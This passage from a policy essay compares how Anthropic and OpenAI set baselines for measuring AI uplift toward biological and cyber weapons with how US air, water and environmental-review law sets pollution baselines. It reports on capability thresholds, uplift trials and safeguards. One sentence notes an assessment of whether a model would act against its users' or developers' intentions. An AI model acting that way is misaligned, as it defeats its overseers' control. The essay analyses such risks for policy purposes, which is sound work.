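| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyberattacks (February 2026) | None | High, as a precaution | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks (September 2026) | None | Critical | Probably not, because the threshold describes what a model can do without human help |

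Measured uplift is normally smaller with a current baseline than with an early one, so a model that stays below a threshold with the early baseline would also stay below it with the current one. Switching to a current baseline could have changed only the decisions to add safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had not used for any earlier model. These safeguards included classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. The ASL-3 threshold concerned whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, and Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023.

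In practice, the control group in its trial had basic internet resources. Their plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 25% on average, and plans by people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was therefore in the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible, since each group had only 8 to 10 people. (Vaccaro and colleagues list the group size as unreported, but Anthropic does give it in the system card.)

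A current baseline would have made the same result look much safer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already on sale, had a ratio of 1.53, so people using it would have scored about 38%. Opus 4's 63% is only about 1.7 times that. Even a perfect score would have been only 2.6 times as high, so if Anthropic had kept the same limits, it would have found any model acceptable.

No model could reach the upper limit, even with the control group Anthropic used, because five times that group's score of 25% is more than 100%. The trial could help show that a model was below the threshold, but it could never produce the ratio that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk.

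Anthropic's decision probably didn't depend on this calculation. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to protect its next most advanced model more strongly even if it had not yet determined that this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before a model required them, and it expected to need practice in running them.

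The company also treated improvement over the previous model as a reason for caution. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reports that it was also better than earlier models at advising novices. An improvement this large would be concerning with either baseline.

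The baseline had a clearer effect on the safeguards' purpose. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes them as meant to prevent extended help with weapons that adds to what is possible "without large language models". The 2024 policy had compared such help with "other available tools", which could have included another company's chatbot. In practice, Anthropic excluded chatbots from the baseline, so it could not excuse a gap in its safeguards because another company's model gave the same help.

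### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, was the first model OpenAI rated High for biology. OpenAI says in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It chose the High rating because its previous models had been close to the threshold and this one was a little better. OpenAI reasoned that recent increases might each look minor but could together take a model across the threshold.

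The test results do not show a large improvement. The model did no better than earlier ones on virology troubleshooting. It had the highest score at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but that score was below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio found that it did about as well as OpenAI's o3 on tasks that did not depend on finding and combining many sources. On ten questions that did, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random selection.

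*ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post about the system card, also describes the model as similar to o3. If OpenAI had asked only how much the model added to o3, it could plausibly have found no meaningful uplift and left the rating below High. This is the clearest case where a current baseline might have changed the decision. A lower rating would have mattered to users because, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), the High rating triggered extra safeguards, such as refusing prompts that might help someone produce a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review.

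The early baseline explains OpenAI's reasoning better than its evidence does. Seven experts spent 3 to 5 hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers from other fields, but that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement. They also found errors that could set back people with some experience by months. These findings support a precautionary rating, but they don't show how much a novice could gain relative to 2021, because none of the biology tests in the system card compared novices using the model with novices using the tools of 2021.

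OpenAI staff also had to answer the objection that the model added nothing to a search engine. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak acknowledging that some people might think models only provide information anyone could find by searching. That objection would also apply with a 2021 baseline, because people had search engines then, whereas the objection that ChatGPT agent added little to o3 would apply only with a current baseline.

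In the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking the same precautionary rating as ChatGPT agent and again said it lacked definitive evidence. It did not treat the earlier release of ChatGPT agent as a reason for a lower rating, although it could have under a current baseline, since attackers would already have had access to a similar model.

### Findings that rely on a small change

Opus 4.1, Anthropic's successor to Opus 4, shows how comparing a model with its predecessor can affect the amount of testing. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, it was only incrementally better than Opus 4. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards but ran no human uplift trials, testing sessions with outside experts or new tests with government partners. Scores on its automated tests changed slightly in both directions. For example, the score on one long virology task rose from 0.84 to 0.86, while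 another fell from 0.72 to 0.67.

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to run full tests only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. The policy defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Small gains would therefore add up, so two successive doublings of effective compute would trigger new tests even though neither would do so alone. If Anthropic had compared each model with the latest release instead, it could have postponed the tests much longer.

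Keeping the same safeguards made the lighter testing less risky, at least for known weapons. But without a new human trial, readers can't tell whether people gained more from Opus 4.1 than from Opus 4.

In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risk remained low with its current safeguards. The comparison is useful for checking a threshold because, if a more capable model has not crossed it, a less capable one probably has not either.

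The comparison with Mythos Preview is less useful for estimating marginal risk, because Anthropic had not made that model generally available. As in the earlier example of Models 3 and 4, a new release can improve only slightly on the best existing model but much more on the models attackers can already obtain. A developer that compares its new model with a restricted one should therefore say whether it is checking a threshold or estimating what the release would add.

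Anthropic made a similar comparison for Claude Sonnet 5, which was less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models and so did not advance its frontier. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already generally available. That comparison is closer to the current baseline, but Anthropic used it when assessing the risk that the model would act against its users' or developers' intentions, not the risk of biological misuse.

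Anthropic also compares models with a trend when it looks for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted. Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI-assisted research and did not treat the threshold as crossed, but admitted that it was less confident in this conclusion as a result. Two months later, it described Mythos 5 as on the expected trendline. If Anthropic had included Mythos Preview in the data for that trendline, the unusually large improvement in April would have made the next one look more normal.

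### Known and novel weapons in 2026

By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had removed the reference to 2023 from its threshold for known weapons (CB-1), but in the model's system card it still measured uplift against 2023 tools. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed CB-1. It applied classifiers and access controls anyway, as it did for other models that could give specific, useful help with such weapons.

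The measured uplift in one trial depends on the baseline. Two outside summaries of the system card, *Section 2* and *Claude Mythos Preview*, report the average number of critical failures in people's plans for reconstructing a virus. It was 11.6 for people with only the internet, about 6.6 for people with Claude Opus 4.6, and 4.3 for people with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview reduced failures by 63% compared with the internet alone, but by about 35% compared with Opus 4.6. Both reductions are considerable, and Anthropic was already using strong safeguards on earlier models, so the choice of baseline probably made no difference to its release decision.

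For novel weapons (CB-2), Anthropic relied on the model's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and in distinguishing feasible plans from infeasible ones. In a trial where participants had to construct catastrophic scenarios, nobody using the model produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. If nobody succeeds with the model, uplift in the chance of complete success is zero or negative regardless of the baseline.

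The meaning of "significantly help" mattered more than the baseline year. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading of CB-2, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help, because they made the relevant teams more productive. It said the threshold was meant to describe a much larger change, such as continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic published this interpretation the month before the May 2026 revision, which gives some support to its later claim that the revision was a clarification.

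The change in wording could have affected the finding for Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That might have crossed the threshold under the February wording if the weapons were destructive enough, but the May wording also required the model to replace scarce expertise. A stricter definition of help can therefore make a threshold harder to cross, as a higher baseline can.

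In September, Anthropic again found that its new model, Mythos 5.1, had crossed CB-1 but fell short of functionally replacing rare experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that this finding depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May. Existing multiple-choice tests would not be enough. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that models now outscore experts on most public tests of this kind, though they mostly scored lower in early 2023. Once several models are near the maximum score, the tests can't show how much a new one adds to either baseline.

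Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 use something close to a current baseline. Another post on Thezvi's blog, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that many biology questions to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8 instead. On those questions, an attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 already gives, so the release adds almost nothing to present tools. This works like a rule that a release must not make things worse, but only for the questions that Anthropic's classifiers catch. Thezvi complains that the range of affected questions is sometimes comically broad, which means the safeguards also burden legitimate users.

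### How cybersecurity differs

OpenAI's cyber thresholds have no baseline year, and the High threshold's wording about removing "existing bottlenecks" could exclude a model that only matches the ability of an earlier one. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber capability. A month later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking became its first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. OpenAI evidently didn't count the bottleneck as already removed by the first model's release, so in this respect its threshold works like a fixed level.

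In the same system card, OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 Thinking the main model to "baseline against", because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. "Baseline" here refers to comparing model versions, and its use does not establish that GPT-5.2 was the baseline for deciding whether GPT-5.4 was High.

OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to describe in terms of uplift. According to OpenAI, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and develop working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out novel strategies against hardened targets given only a general goal. On a plain reading, Astra would still meet the first criterion if a rival model had the same ability. The second is less clear, because a strategy that another model has already used might no longer be novel.

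In cybersecurity, what a fixed level of ability means in practice can change over time. Reconstructing a known virus is the same task in 2026 as in 2021, although the tools have improved. But a "hardened" computer system in 2026 may be much harder to attack than one from 2021, because developers have fixed old flaws and added defences. Attackers may also have better tools, so attacks could be easier or harder overall. A test with 2021 software would make a modern model look more dangerous to present systems than it was, while a test with current software would reflect changes in both the model and the defences.

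OpenAI faced a small version of this problem with ChatGPT agent because it had replaced some of its hacking puzzles with newer, harder ones, on which models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower. For a fair comparison, it reran o3 and o4-mini on the new set. All three models performed similarly, and none completed a simulated attack on an online retailer's network without partial solution code. OpenAI therefore left ChatGPT agent below High for cybersecurity, though it treated the model as High for biology.

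Neither result suggests that a current baseline would have changed the cyber decision. The model added little beyond o3 and could not complete the harder task. The biological rating was different because OpenAI thought a series of small improvements had brought the model near the threshold.

Anthropic's most restrictive release decision among these cases had little to do with a capability threshold. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Selected partners could use it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold and instead called for ongoing assessment. Its summary of findings on the model under the 2026 policy covered autonomy and chemical and biological weapons, but not cyberattacks.

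Anthropic's decision to withhold the model makes more sense with a current baseline than with an abstract level of ability. If attackers could not yet obtain a similar model, withholding this one would give defenders time to repair their systems. It would have helped much less if an equally capable open-weight model had been available. This is an inference about the effect of withholding the model, and it does not show that Anthropic chose a current baseline.

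Anthropic found the next model, Mythos 5, far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing attacks, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Which comparison matters depends on which models attackers can already use. If most could use Opus 4.8 but not Mythos Preview, the larger difference would be the relevant one for a public release without safeguards.

### What the companies could disclose

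For Opus 4, Anthropic published the scores of people with and without the model, as well as the ratio for an older model, so readers can estimate uplift from two baselines. It also noted that Deloitte, which marked the plans, had updated its marking scheme. This probably explains why the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was lower in the second trial.

The ChatGPT agent system card is less helpful because it repeats OpenAI's High threshold without mentioning the 2021 baseline. OpenAI also asked experts to compare the model with other models and resources they knew, but did not publish those comparisons separately. Separate ratings against a search engine, o3 and the best competing model would have shown whether the experts thought the danger came from this release or from several years of progress.

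When OpenAI and Anthropic explained their safeguards for ChatGPT agent and Opus 4, neither argued that competitors' models made weaker safeguards acceptable. They may or may not have considered those models privately. OpenAI could report whether "baseline risk from other deployments" affected its judgement of the safeguards, and which models it considered. If there was no effect, OpenAI could say so in one sentence.

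For cybersecurity, a company could describe an attacker's skills, budget and existing AI tools, then report how far that attacker got with and without the new model. It should use the same current targets in both tests and say whether the existing tools had safeguards. For a model that works without human help, the company could run the best available alternative on the same targets. Readers could then tell whether a High or Critical rating reflected a new ability or one that attackers already had.

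## Do small permitted increases add up? Air and water law

OpenAI's and Anthropic's release decisions between May 2025 and September 2026 cover too short a period to show whether a fixed baseline can keep small increases from adding up. American pollution law has a record of several decades, during which regulators have had to decide how much dirtier clean air and water may become when many companies each want to add a little pollution.

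### The air-quality increment

The Clean Air Act sets national limits on the concentrations of several common pollutants in outdoor air. At first, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did nothing to stop pollution from rising to these limits in places where the air was much cleaner than they required. The Sierra Club sued, the courts ordered EPA to act, and in 1977 Congress wrote a programme for the "prevention of significant deterioration" into the Act.

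*Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (Stensvaag, 2005) explains how the law limits the concentration of a pollutant in an area's air. The baseline concentration is the amount already present when the first large new plant applies for a permit. The increment is the most that the concentration may rise above the baseline, whoever causes the rise. Adding the two gives a local ceiling, which applies unless the national limit is lower.

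Increments are small in national parks and wilderness areas and larger in most of the country. For PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), the usual increment is 17 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), averaged over a year. The table combines two hypothetical examples from the second part of the article, Stensvaag (2006), and applies that increment to them.

| Event | Rise in PM10 (µg/m³) | Concentration (µg/m³) | Increment left (µg/m³) |
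|---|---|---|---|
| First large plant applies for a permit (baseline) | | 20 | 17 |
| The state relaxes an older plant's limit, and it emits 15 more tons a year | +2 | 22 | 15 |
| The new plant opens and emits 60 tons a year | +7 | 29 | 8 |
| Small sources emit 25 more tons a year | +3 | 32 | 5 |

If another company then proposed a plant that would add 6 µg/m³, the plant would push the concentration above the ceiling of 37 µg/m³. The company could install better controls, build somewhere else or persuade an existing plant to cut its emissions. A separate limit of 10 µg/m³ for each project would have allowed this plant and any number of similar ones. The increment prevents that buildup because all projects share the same 17 µg/m³. Even sources too small to need a permit use some of it, and in principle they could use it all.

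But the increment does not keep each increase small. In 2001, EPA approved looser limits for a fibreglass insulation plant that was likely to use 23.5 of the 30 µg/m³ available for PM10 over 24 hours, leaving 6.5 for all other sources. A state may save part of an increment for later projects but does not have to.

### When the count starts

The programme starts the count for large plants on a national date that depends on the pollutant. The Illinois General Assembly's *Major Source Baseline Date* gives 6 January 1975 for PM10 and sulphur dioxide, 8 February 1988 for nitrogen dioxide, and 20 October 2010 for finer particles (PM2.5). Under *42 U.S.C. § 7479*, pollution from a large plant whose construction began after the 1975 date counts against the increment and cannot be included in the baseline.

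Pollution from small sources starts to count toward the permitted increase only when a large plant in the area completes a permit application. Traffic and small factories can make the air dirtier for years before that, and their pollution becomes part of the baseline. EPA tried to set one date for the whole country, but a federal appeals court rejected this in 1979, partly because Congress wanted the baseline to come from actual measurements of local air.

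The date applies to a whole "baseline area", which in some places was an entire state, so a single plant could start the count hundreds of miles away. EPA worried that this would restrict growth unnecessarily, so it let states divide their areas into smaller ones. If no large plant had significantly affected one of the new areas, its old baseline date no longer applied, and the count would start again with the next application.

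Suppose small sources in such an area had raised PM10 from 20 to 25 µg/m³. After the change, the baseline would be at least 25 and the ceiling at least 42, instead of 37. Something similar happened in Wyoming's Powder River Basin in the 1990s, when EPA said dust from coal mines and other small sources would no longer use up the increment.

Stensvaag found that at least 20 states had resized their baseline areas, and that EPA had not refused a request in more than 20 years. Some of the changes kept the old dates, as in North Dakota, and EPA said it might refuse a request that interfered with managing air quality. Still, governments could fairly easily move a baseline that new plants could not. Similarly, a company can change its own baseline by rewriting its policy, as Anthropic did when it removed 2023 from its threshold for known weapons.

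### Keeping track of the increment

EPA estimates how much of an increment is left by keeping an inventory of emissions and using computer models to calculate how much they raise the concentration. Its manual for permit reviewers says that "no determination of the baseline concentration needs to be made". Congress seems to have expected the simplest method, which is to measure the air and subtract the reading from the ceiling, because the Act requires permit applicants to supply monitoring data, normally for a full year.

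EPA preferred models because a monitor can't measure pollution from a plant that hasn't been built, and readings in clean areas vary a lot at random. A monitor also can't separate pollution that counts against the increment from pollution that the law excludes. According to the U.S. Code's *Increments and ceilings*, states can exclude dust from construction and pollution from new sources outside the United States, among other things.

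These exclusions can let pollution rise well beyond the permitted increment. Suppose a monitor shows that PM10 has risen from 20 to 30 µg/m³, but 6 of the additional 10 come from excluded sources. Officially, the area has used only 4 µg/m³ of its increment and has 13 left, so the concentration people breathe could reach 43 µg/m³ instead of 37.

Stensvaag accepts that regulators need models to predict the effect of a new plant, but argues that they could check the predictions once the plant is running. Regulators already do this for the national limits. They use models to set emission rules that will meet the limits, then enforce the limits by measuring the air. For increments, he found that EPA reran the models instead of measuring the air. EPA also told applicants that if a simple model predicted a violation, they could try a more sophisticated one that might not predict one.

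Tracking how much of the increment has been used gets harder as more plants open. Each plant uses a different amount at every point its smoke reaches, so a company proposing a new plant has to work out how much earlier plants have used at each of those points. It also has to find out about small sources that never needed a permit. In 1979, the lawyer John Quarles predicted that these bookkeeping problems might become overwhelming.

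Stensvaag searched almost 30 years of official notices and found no written local ceiling. He concluded that EPA had run the programme to allow as much industrial growth as possible. He calls his conclusions "highly impressionistic" because he relied on published rules, notices and court cases rather than the hundreds of individual permits. His articles are good evidence that regulators tracked the increments poorly up to 2006, but they don't show how much the air deteriorated or how much worse it would have been without the programme.

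### Letting a plant choose its past

Regulators also need a baseline for each existing plant, because these plants generally need a permit only for a change that significantly increases their emissions. Under a 1980 rule, the baseline was normally the plant's average emissions over the two years before the change. The plant's operator could use a different period after persuading the regulator that it was more representative.

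EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (December 2002) began letting most plants use any two consecutive years from the previous ten as their baseline, while electric utilities could look back five years.

Suppose a factory emitted 1,000 tons a year eight years ago but only 600 tons a year over the last two years because demand fell. It plans a renovation that will bring emissions to 950 tons a year. The factory does not need a permit for the change because 950 tons is 50 less than it emitted in the earlier period, even though it is 350 more than in the last two years.

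The factory can choose only years for which it has adequate records. It must also subtract any emissions that would exceed a legal limit imposed since then, so it cannot use the look-back to undo a reduction that the law required.

States and environmental groups challenged the rule in *New York v. EPA*, but the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the look-back period on 24 June 2005. The court found that Congress had not said how to calculate an increase in emissions, so it asked only whether EPA's method was a permissible reading of the law and whether EPA had explained it adequately (opinion reproduced in ELR, 2011).

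A recent baseline has a disadvantage too, as EPA's explanation shows. Under the 1980 rule, a factory that produced less during a recession ended up with a lower baseline and might need a permit just to return to normal production. New Jersey's environmental agency told EPA that the rule also discouraged factories from reducing pollution voluntarily. EPA commissioned a study of nine industries, which found business cycles of three to eight years and recommended using at least ten years of data. Environmental groups objected that a factory with a short cycle could choose the highest of two or three peaks, but the court accepted a single ten-year period because it was simpler than deciding each case separately.

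The evidence about the rule's effect on pollution was weak. One study predicted that it would let 1,273 large sources in twelve states emit nearly 1.4 million tons more. EPA replied that the study had assumed, without proof, that these sources would return to their highest past emissions. EPA's analysis suggested that only about 3% of sources might get a higher baseline, but EPA lacked the data to tell whether total emissions would rise or fall. The court deferred to EPA's prediction that the effect would be small, and said EPA had a duty to find out whether that prediction was right.

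The court did not accept EPA's rule on records, which let a factory keep no record of its prediction or its later emissions if it saw no "reasonable possibility" of a significant increase. The court asked how EPA could catch a factory that had predicted wrongly if the evidence did not exist, and sent this part of the rule back to the agency. The missing records matter because, under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a change that causes a significant increase counts as a major modification whatever the factory predicted.

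Poor records would also affect the increment. If the factory was emitting 600 tons on its area's baseline date, the additional 350 tons use up some of the increment even though the factory didn't need a permit. The next company that applies to build nearby would have to discover those 350 tons itself.

### Minor discharges into clean water

Water law protects clean rivers and lakes through "antidegradation" rules. States must protect any use that a body of water has supported on or after 28 November 1975, such as fishing or swimming, along with the water quality that the use requires. The words "on or after" extend this protection to uses that begin later. If a river was too dirty for trout in 1975 but recovered enough to support them in 1990, the state must protect the trout from then on, even if the water quality later declines. This baseline therefore moves only towards cleaner water.

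However, a very clean river could get much dirtier before its trout died. A second layer of protection, Tier 2, covers water cleaner than fishing and swimming require. A state can let this water get dirtier only if a review finds that doing so is necessary for important economic or social development. Reviewing every small discharge would take a lot of work, so some states exempted those they considered minor, or "de minimis".

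West Virginia based its exemption on a river's assimilative capacity, which is how much more of a pollutant it can take before it breaches the quality standard. A discharge could use up to 10% of the available capacity without a Tier 2 review. In *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Horinko*, Goodwin (2003), the federal district judge, found enough evidence to support EPA's approval of this exemption, but held EPA's approval of the state's procedures arbitrary because other parts of them were faulty.

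An invented river shows how such exemptions could accumulate. The standard allows 10 milligrams of a pollutant per litre, and the river contains 2, so its capacity is 8. If each new discharge uses 10% of the original capacity, or 0.8 milligrams, ten discharges use all of it. If each uses 10% of whatever capacity remains, the steps get smaller, but ten of them still leave only

*8 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 2.8*

milligrams per litre. The river would then contain about 7.2 milligrams instead of 2, and the state would not have reviewed any of the discharges.

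To prevent this, EPA has advised states that exempt small discharges to cap their combined effect as well. If the cap in the example were 20% of the original capacity, exempt discharges could add no more than 1.6 milligrams in total. Two discharges of 0.8 milligrams would reach the cap, and the state would have to review a third, however small. The cap works like the air-quality increment, except that reaching it triggers a review, which may still allow more pollution if the state finds a good enough reason.

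According to ELR's case summary, *Kentucky Waterways Alliance v. Johnson* (2008), EPA approved Kentucky's exemptions for six categories of discharge, five of them on the grounds that they would cause only a de minimis loss of water quality. On 3 September 2008, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that EPA had not done enough to determine whether the loss would be de minimis. Judge Cook's opinion for the court on this point, also titled *Kentucky Waterways Alliance v. Johnson* (2008), sent all six exemptions back to EPA.

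A state can therefore exempt small discharges, but EPA needs evidence that they are small before it approves the exemption. This is easier to check with a limit set as a share of the river's capacity than with a list of categories, but such a limit doesn't restrict the combined total unless there is also a cap.

There is little evidence about how well these water rules have worked, and Kentucky's experience is discouraging. According to *Kentucky Antidegradation Implementation Rules* (Ettinger, 2009), the state had been working on its Tier 2 rules since the early 1990s. EPA rejected them in 1997 and 2000, then approved a version in 2005 that the court overturned in 2008. The rules were still unsettled in December 2009. Ettinger was a lawyer at an environmental group, not a neutral observer, but the dates alone show how long a government can take to agree on what counts as minor.

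### What carries over to AI

Small increases in AI uplift add up much as they do in the pollution cases. Many companies each add an amount that can look harmless, and the public is exposed to the total. In the example of the five AI models, the third model would have used up a shared allowance of 10 points above the 2021 baseline, whichever company released it.

AI testing has similar exemptions. Anthropic's 2025 rule for repeating full tests worked like a cumulative cap, because small improvements added up until they triggered new tests. Its later rule for extra analyses between Risk Reports is closer to exempting each discharge with no cap on the total, because each new analysis resets the comparison.

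The air programme also suggests that leaving sources out of the count can defeat the purpose of counting. States can ignore new foreign sources of air pollution. A national AI allowance that similarly ignored foreign models would be of limited use if attackers could download them.

### Where the comparison fails

Pollution adds up more simply than uplift. If two plants each add 7 µg/m³ at the same place and time, together they add 14. The gains from similar AI models overlap, and attackers can combine different models, so a regulator could not track total uplift by adding up each model's uplift. It would have to estimate what attackers could do with everything available.

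That total is also much harder to measure. Monitors can measure the particles in the air year after year, but no instrument can measure how likely attackers are to succeed. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the range for the uplift from AI was about 17 percentage points wide, which is more than a 10-point allowance. Air regulators came to rely on models of pollution even though they could have measured it. AI regulators would have to rely on estimates, often from companies that benefit when the estimates are low.

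This kind of pollution is also easier to reverse. If a plant closes or installs filters, the air gets cleaner and there is room for a new plant. Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model in the same way. Better defences might reduce the danger, but any allowance these models use up could stay used up for years, so regulators would need to set it more cautiously than an air-quality increment.

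Finally, air and water regulators can refuse a permit when the allowance runs out, but no regulator allots uplift among AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each apply thresholds to their own models, and if one company's model uses up what would be a safe total, the other company's threshold stays the same. A government could create a shared allowance, but it would have to decide who gets it. The air programme has mostly given increments to whoever applied first. The same rule for AI would give developers a reason to release models early, before a competitor used up the allowance.

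## Can present conditions serve as the baseline? Environmental review, species and land

US air and water programmes count pollution from a past date. Many other environmental laws compare a project with conditions at the time of the decision, as an AI developer does when it uses a current baseline. Courts and legislators have had to deal with present conditions that were already badly degraded, baselines that existed only on paper, and baselines that someone could change for their own benefit.

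### Shifting baseline syndrome

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists took as normal the fish stocks that existed when they began their careers. If stocks fell during those careers, the next generation measured new losses from the lower level. Suppose a stock halves in each of three generations. Each generation measures a loss of 50%, but only an eighth of the original stock is left at the end.

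Interviews with three generations of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California later found a similar pattern. When asked which species had once been abundant but were now depleted, old fishers named about five times as many as young ones. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. That figure may exaggerate the decline, because someone who has fished for fifty years has had more chances to have an exceptional day. But longer careers would not explain why few young fishers knew that large species had ever been common.

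Lawmakers can make the same mistake by choosing a fixed baseline date that falls after most of the damage. The Solutions Journal describes laws that require fish populations to return to their level of, say, 20 years earlier, when they were already depleted compared with 50 years earlier.

### Actual and permitted pollution at a refinery

Under the California Environmental Quality Act, a public agency must prepare a full environmental report before it approves a project that may significantly harm the environment. To judge the harm, the agency normally compares the project with the physical conditions that exist when the analysis begins.

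The Supreme Court of California's *Communities for a Better Environment v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2010) concerned a ConocoPhillips refinery in Los Angeles. To make low-sulphur diesel, the company planned to run its existing boilers and power plant harder to produce more steam. The regional air district estimated that the whole project would add 237 to 456 pounds of nitrogen oxides a day, above its threshold of 55 for a significant effect. But 201 to 420 of those pounds would come from the steam equipment, which would stay within the limits of its existing permits. The district included all emissions allowed by those permits in the baseline, so it counted only the remainder.

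| Baseline | Increase in nitrogen oxides (pounds a day) | Above the threshold of 55? |
|---|---|---|
| What the old permits allowed | 36 (calculated) | No |
| What the refinery actually emitted | 237 to 456 | Yes |

The district approved the project without a full report, and the court ruled that the district should have used actual emissions as the baseline. A boiler normally ran at its maximum only when another was shut down for maintenance, so a baseline with all of them at full power did not reflect how the refinery operated. The court called comparisons of this kind "illusory".

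ConocoPhillips argued that its permits gave it a right to run the boilers at those levels. The court answered that the review would not take the permits away, and that the district had to analyse the project's true effects even if the company's rights prevented it from imposing a particular remedy. The court thus separated how much harm a project does from what a regulator can do about it.

It did not say how to measure actual emissions, which vary with the season, the oil supply and the market. It accepted that peaks can matter as much as averages, but warned that relying too much on short periods might encourage companies to increase operations temporarily to get a higher baseline. This left considerable room for choice. According to Perkins Coie, a law firm, a state appeal court in 2020 let the same district use "near-peak" emissions, set at the 98th percentile, as the baseline for a refinery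 modernisation. The state's Supreme Court declined to review the case but ordered the opinion depublished, so nobody can rely on it as precedent.

Another drawback of using actual conditions is that they include harm that should never have happened. The court cited earlier cases in which the baseline for a quarry included damage from illegal mining and clearing, and the baseline for an airport included several years of operation and expansion without a required permit. A regulator might be able to punish such violations separately, but in the environmental review the earlier damage made the new project's effect look smaller.

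### Existing conditions or a forecast

Three years later, in *Neighbors for Smart Rail v. Exposition Metro Line Construction Authority* (2013), the Supreme Court of California considered whether an agency could use future conditions instead. The authority building a light-rail line from Culver City to Santa Monica had approved it in 2010, but had assessed its effects on traffic and air quality only against conditions predicted for 2030.

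The court held that an agency may leave out the comparison with existing conditions only if that comparison would be misleading or would tell readers nothing useful. It gave several reasons for preferring existing conditions:

- A comparison with the distant future leaves out the harm a project does in its early years. People might accept that harm for a long-term benefit, but they need to know how bad it will be and how long it will last.
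- An agency can usually measure existing conditions directly, whereas errors in a forecast grow with time. For example, a population growing 1% a year from 2007 would be 26% larger by 2030. If the true rate were 1.5%, it would be 41% larger.
- Members of the public can check a description of present conditions against what they know, but most cannot check a statistical model.
- An agency free to choose any future year could pick one in which other changes would hide the project's effects.

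These reasons favour a current baseline over a forecast, but they are much weaker against a past baseline. Measuring from a past baseline includes a project's early effects, and it requires no prediction if somebody took good measurements at the time. The point about public knowledge still counts against a past baseline, although the young fishers in Mexico knew the present Gulf well and did not know what it had lost.

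Existing conditions can also be a misleading baseline. In a hypothetical the court repeats, a factory emits 1,000 pounds of a pollutant a day, and rules already adopted will reduce this to 500 by 2020. A new project would hold emissions at 750, which is 250 pounds a day less than the present level but 250 more than the 2020 level without the project. The court allows agencies to adjust the baseline for major changes expected before a project starts operating, and to report a project's effects against both existing and future conditions.

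The court found no evidence that justified leaving out existing conditions for the rail line. It still let the approval stand because it thought the omission had not deprived anyone of substantial information, though that part of the opinion lacked a majority. The Act does not limit total harm. An agency can approve a project with serious effects if it finds that other considerations outweigh them.

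Small increases could still add up under the rail authority's test for traffic. At intersections that would be badly congested in 2030 anyway, the authority counted a delay as significant only if the line added at least four seconds. Five projects that each added 3.9 seconds would lengthen the wait by 19.5 seconds, yet none would count as significant. California's rules address this by separately requiring the agency to analyse cumulative effects, which combine the project's effects with those of other projects that cause related harm. The agency can therefore use a current baseline for the project itself and still account for the total.

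### Salmon and the "slow slide into oblivion"

The federal Endangered Species Act does set a limit, requiring federal agencies to make sure that their actions are not likely to jeopardize the continued existence of a protected species. Before acting, they consult a wildlife agency, which gives its conclusions in a "biological opinion".

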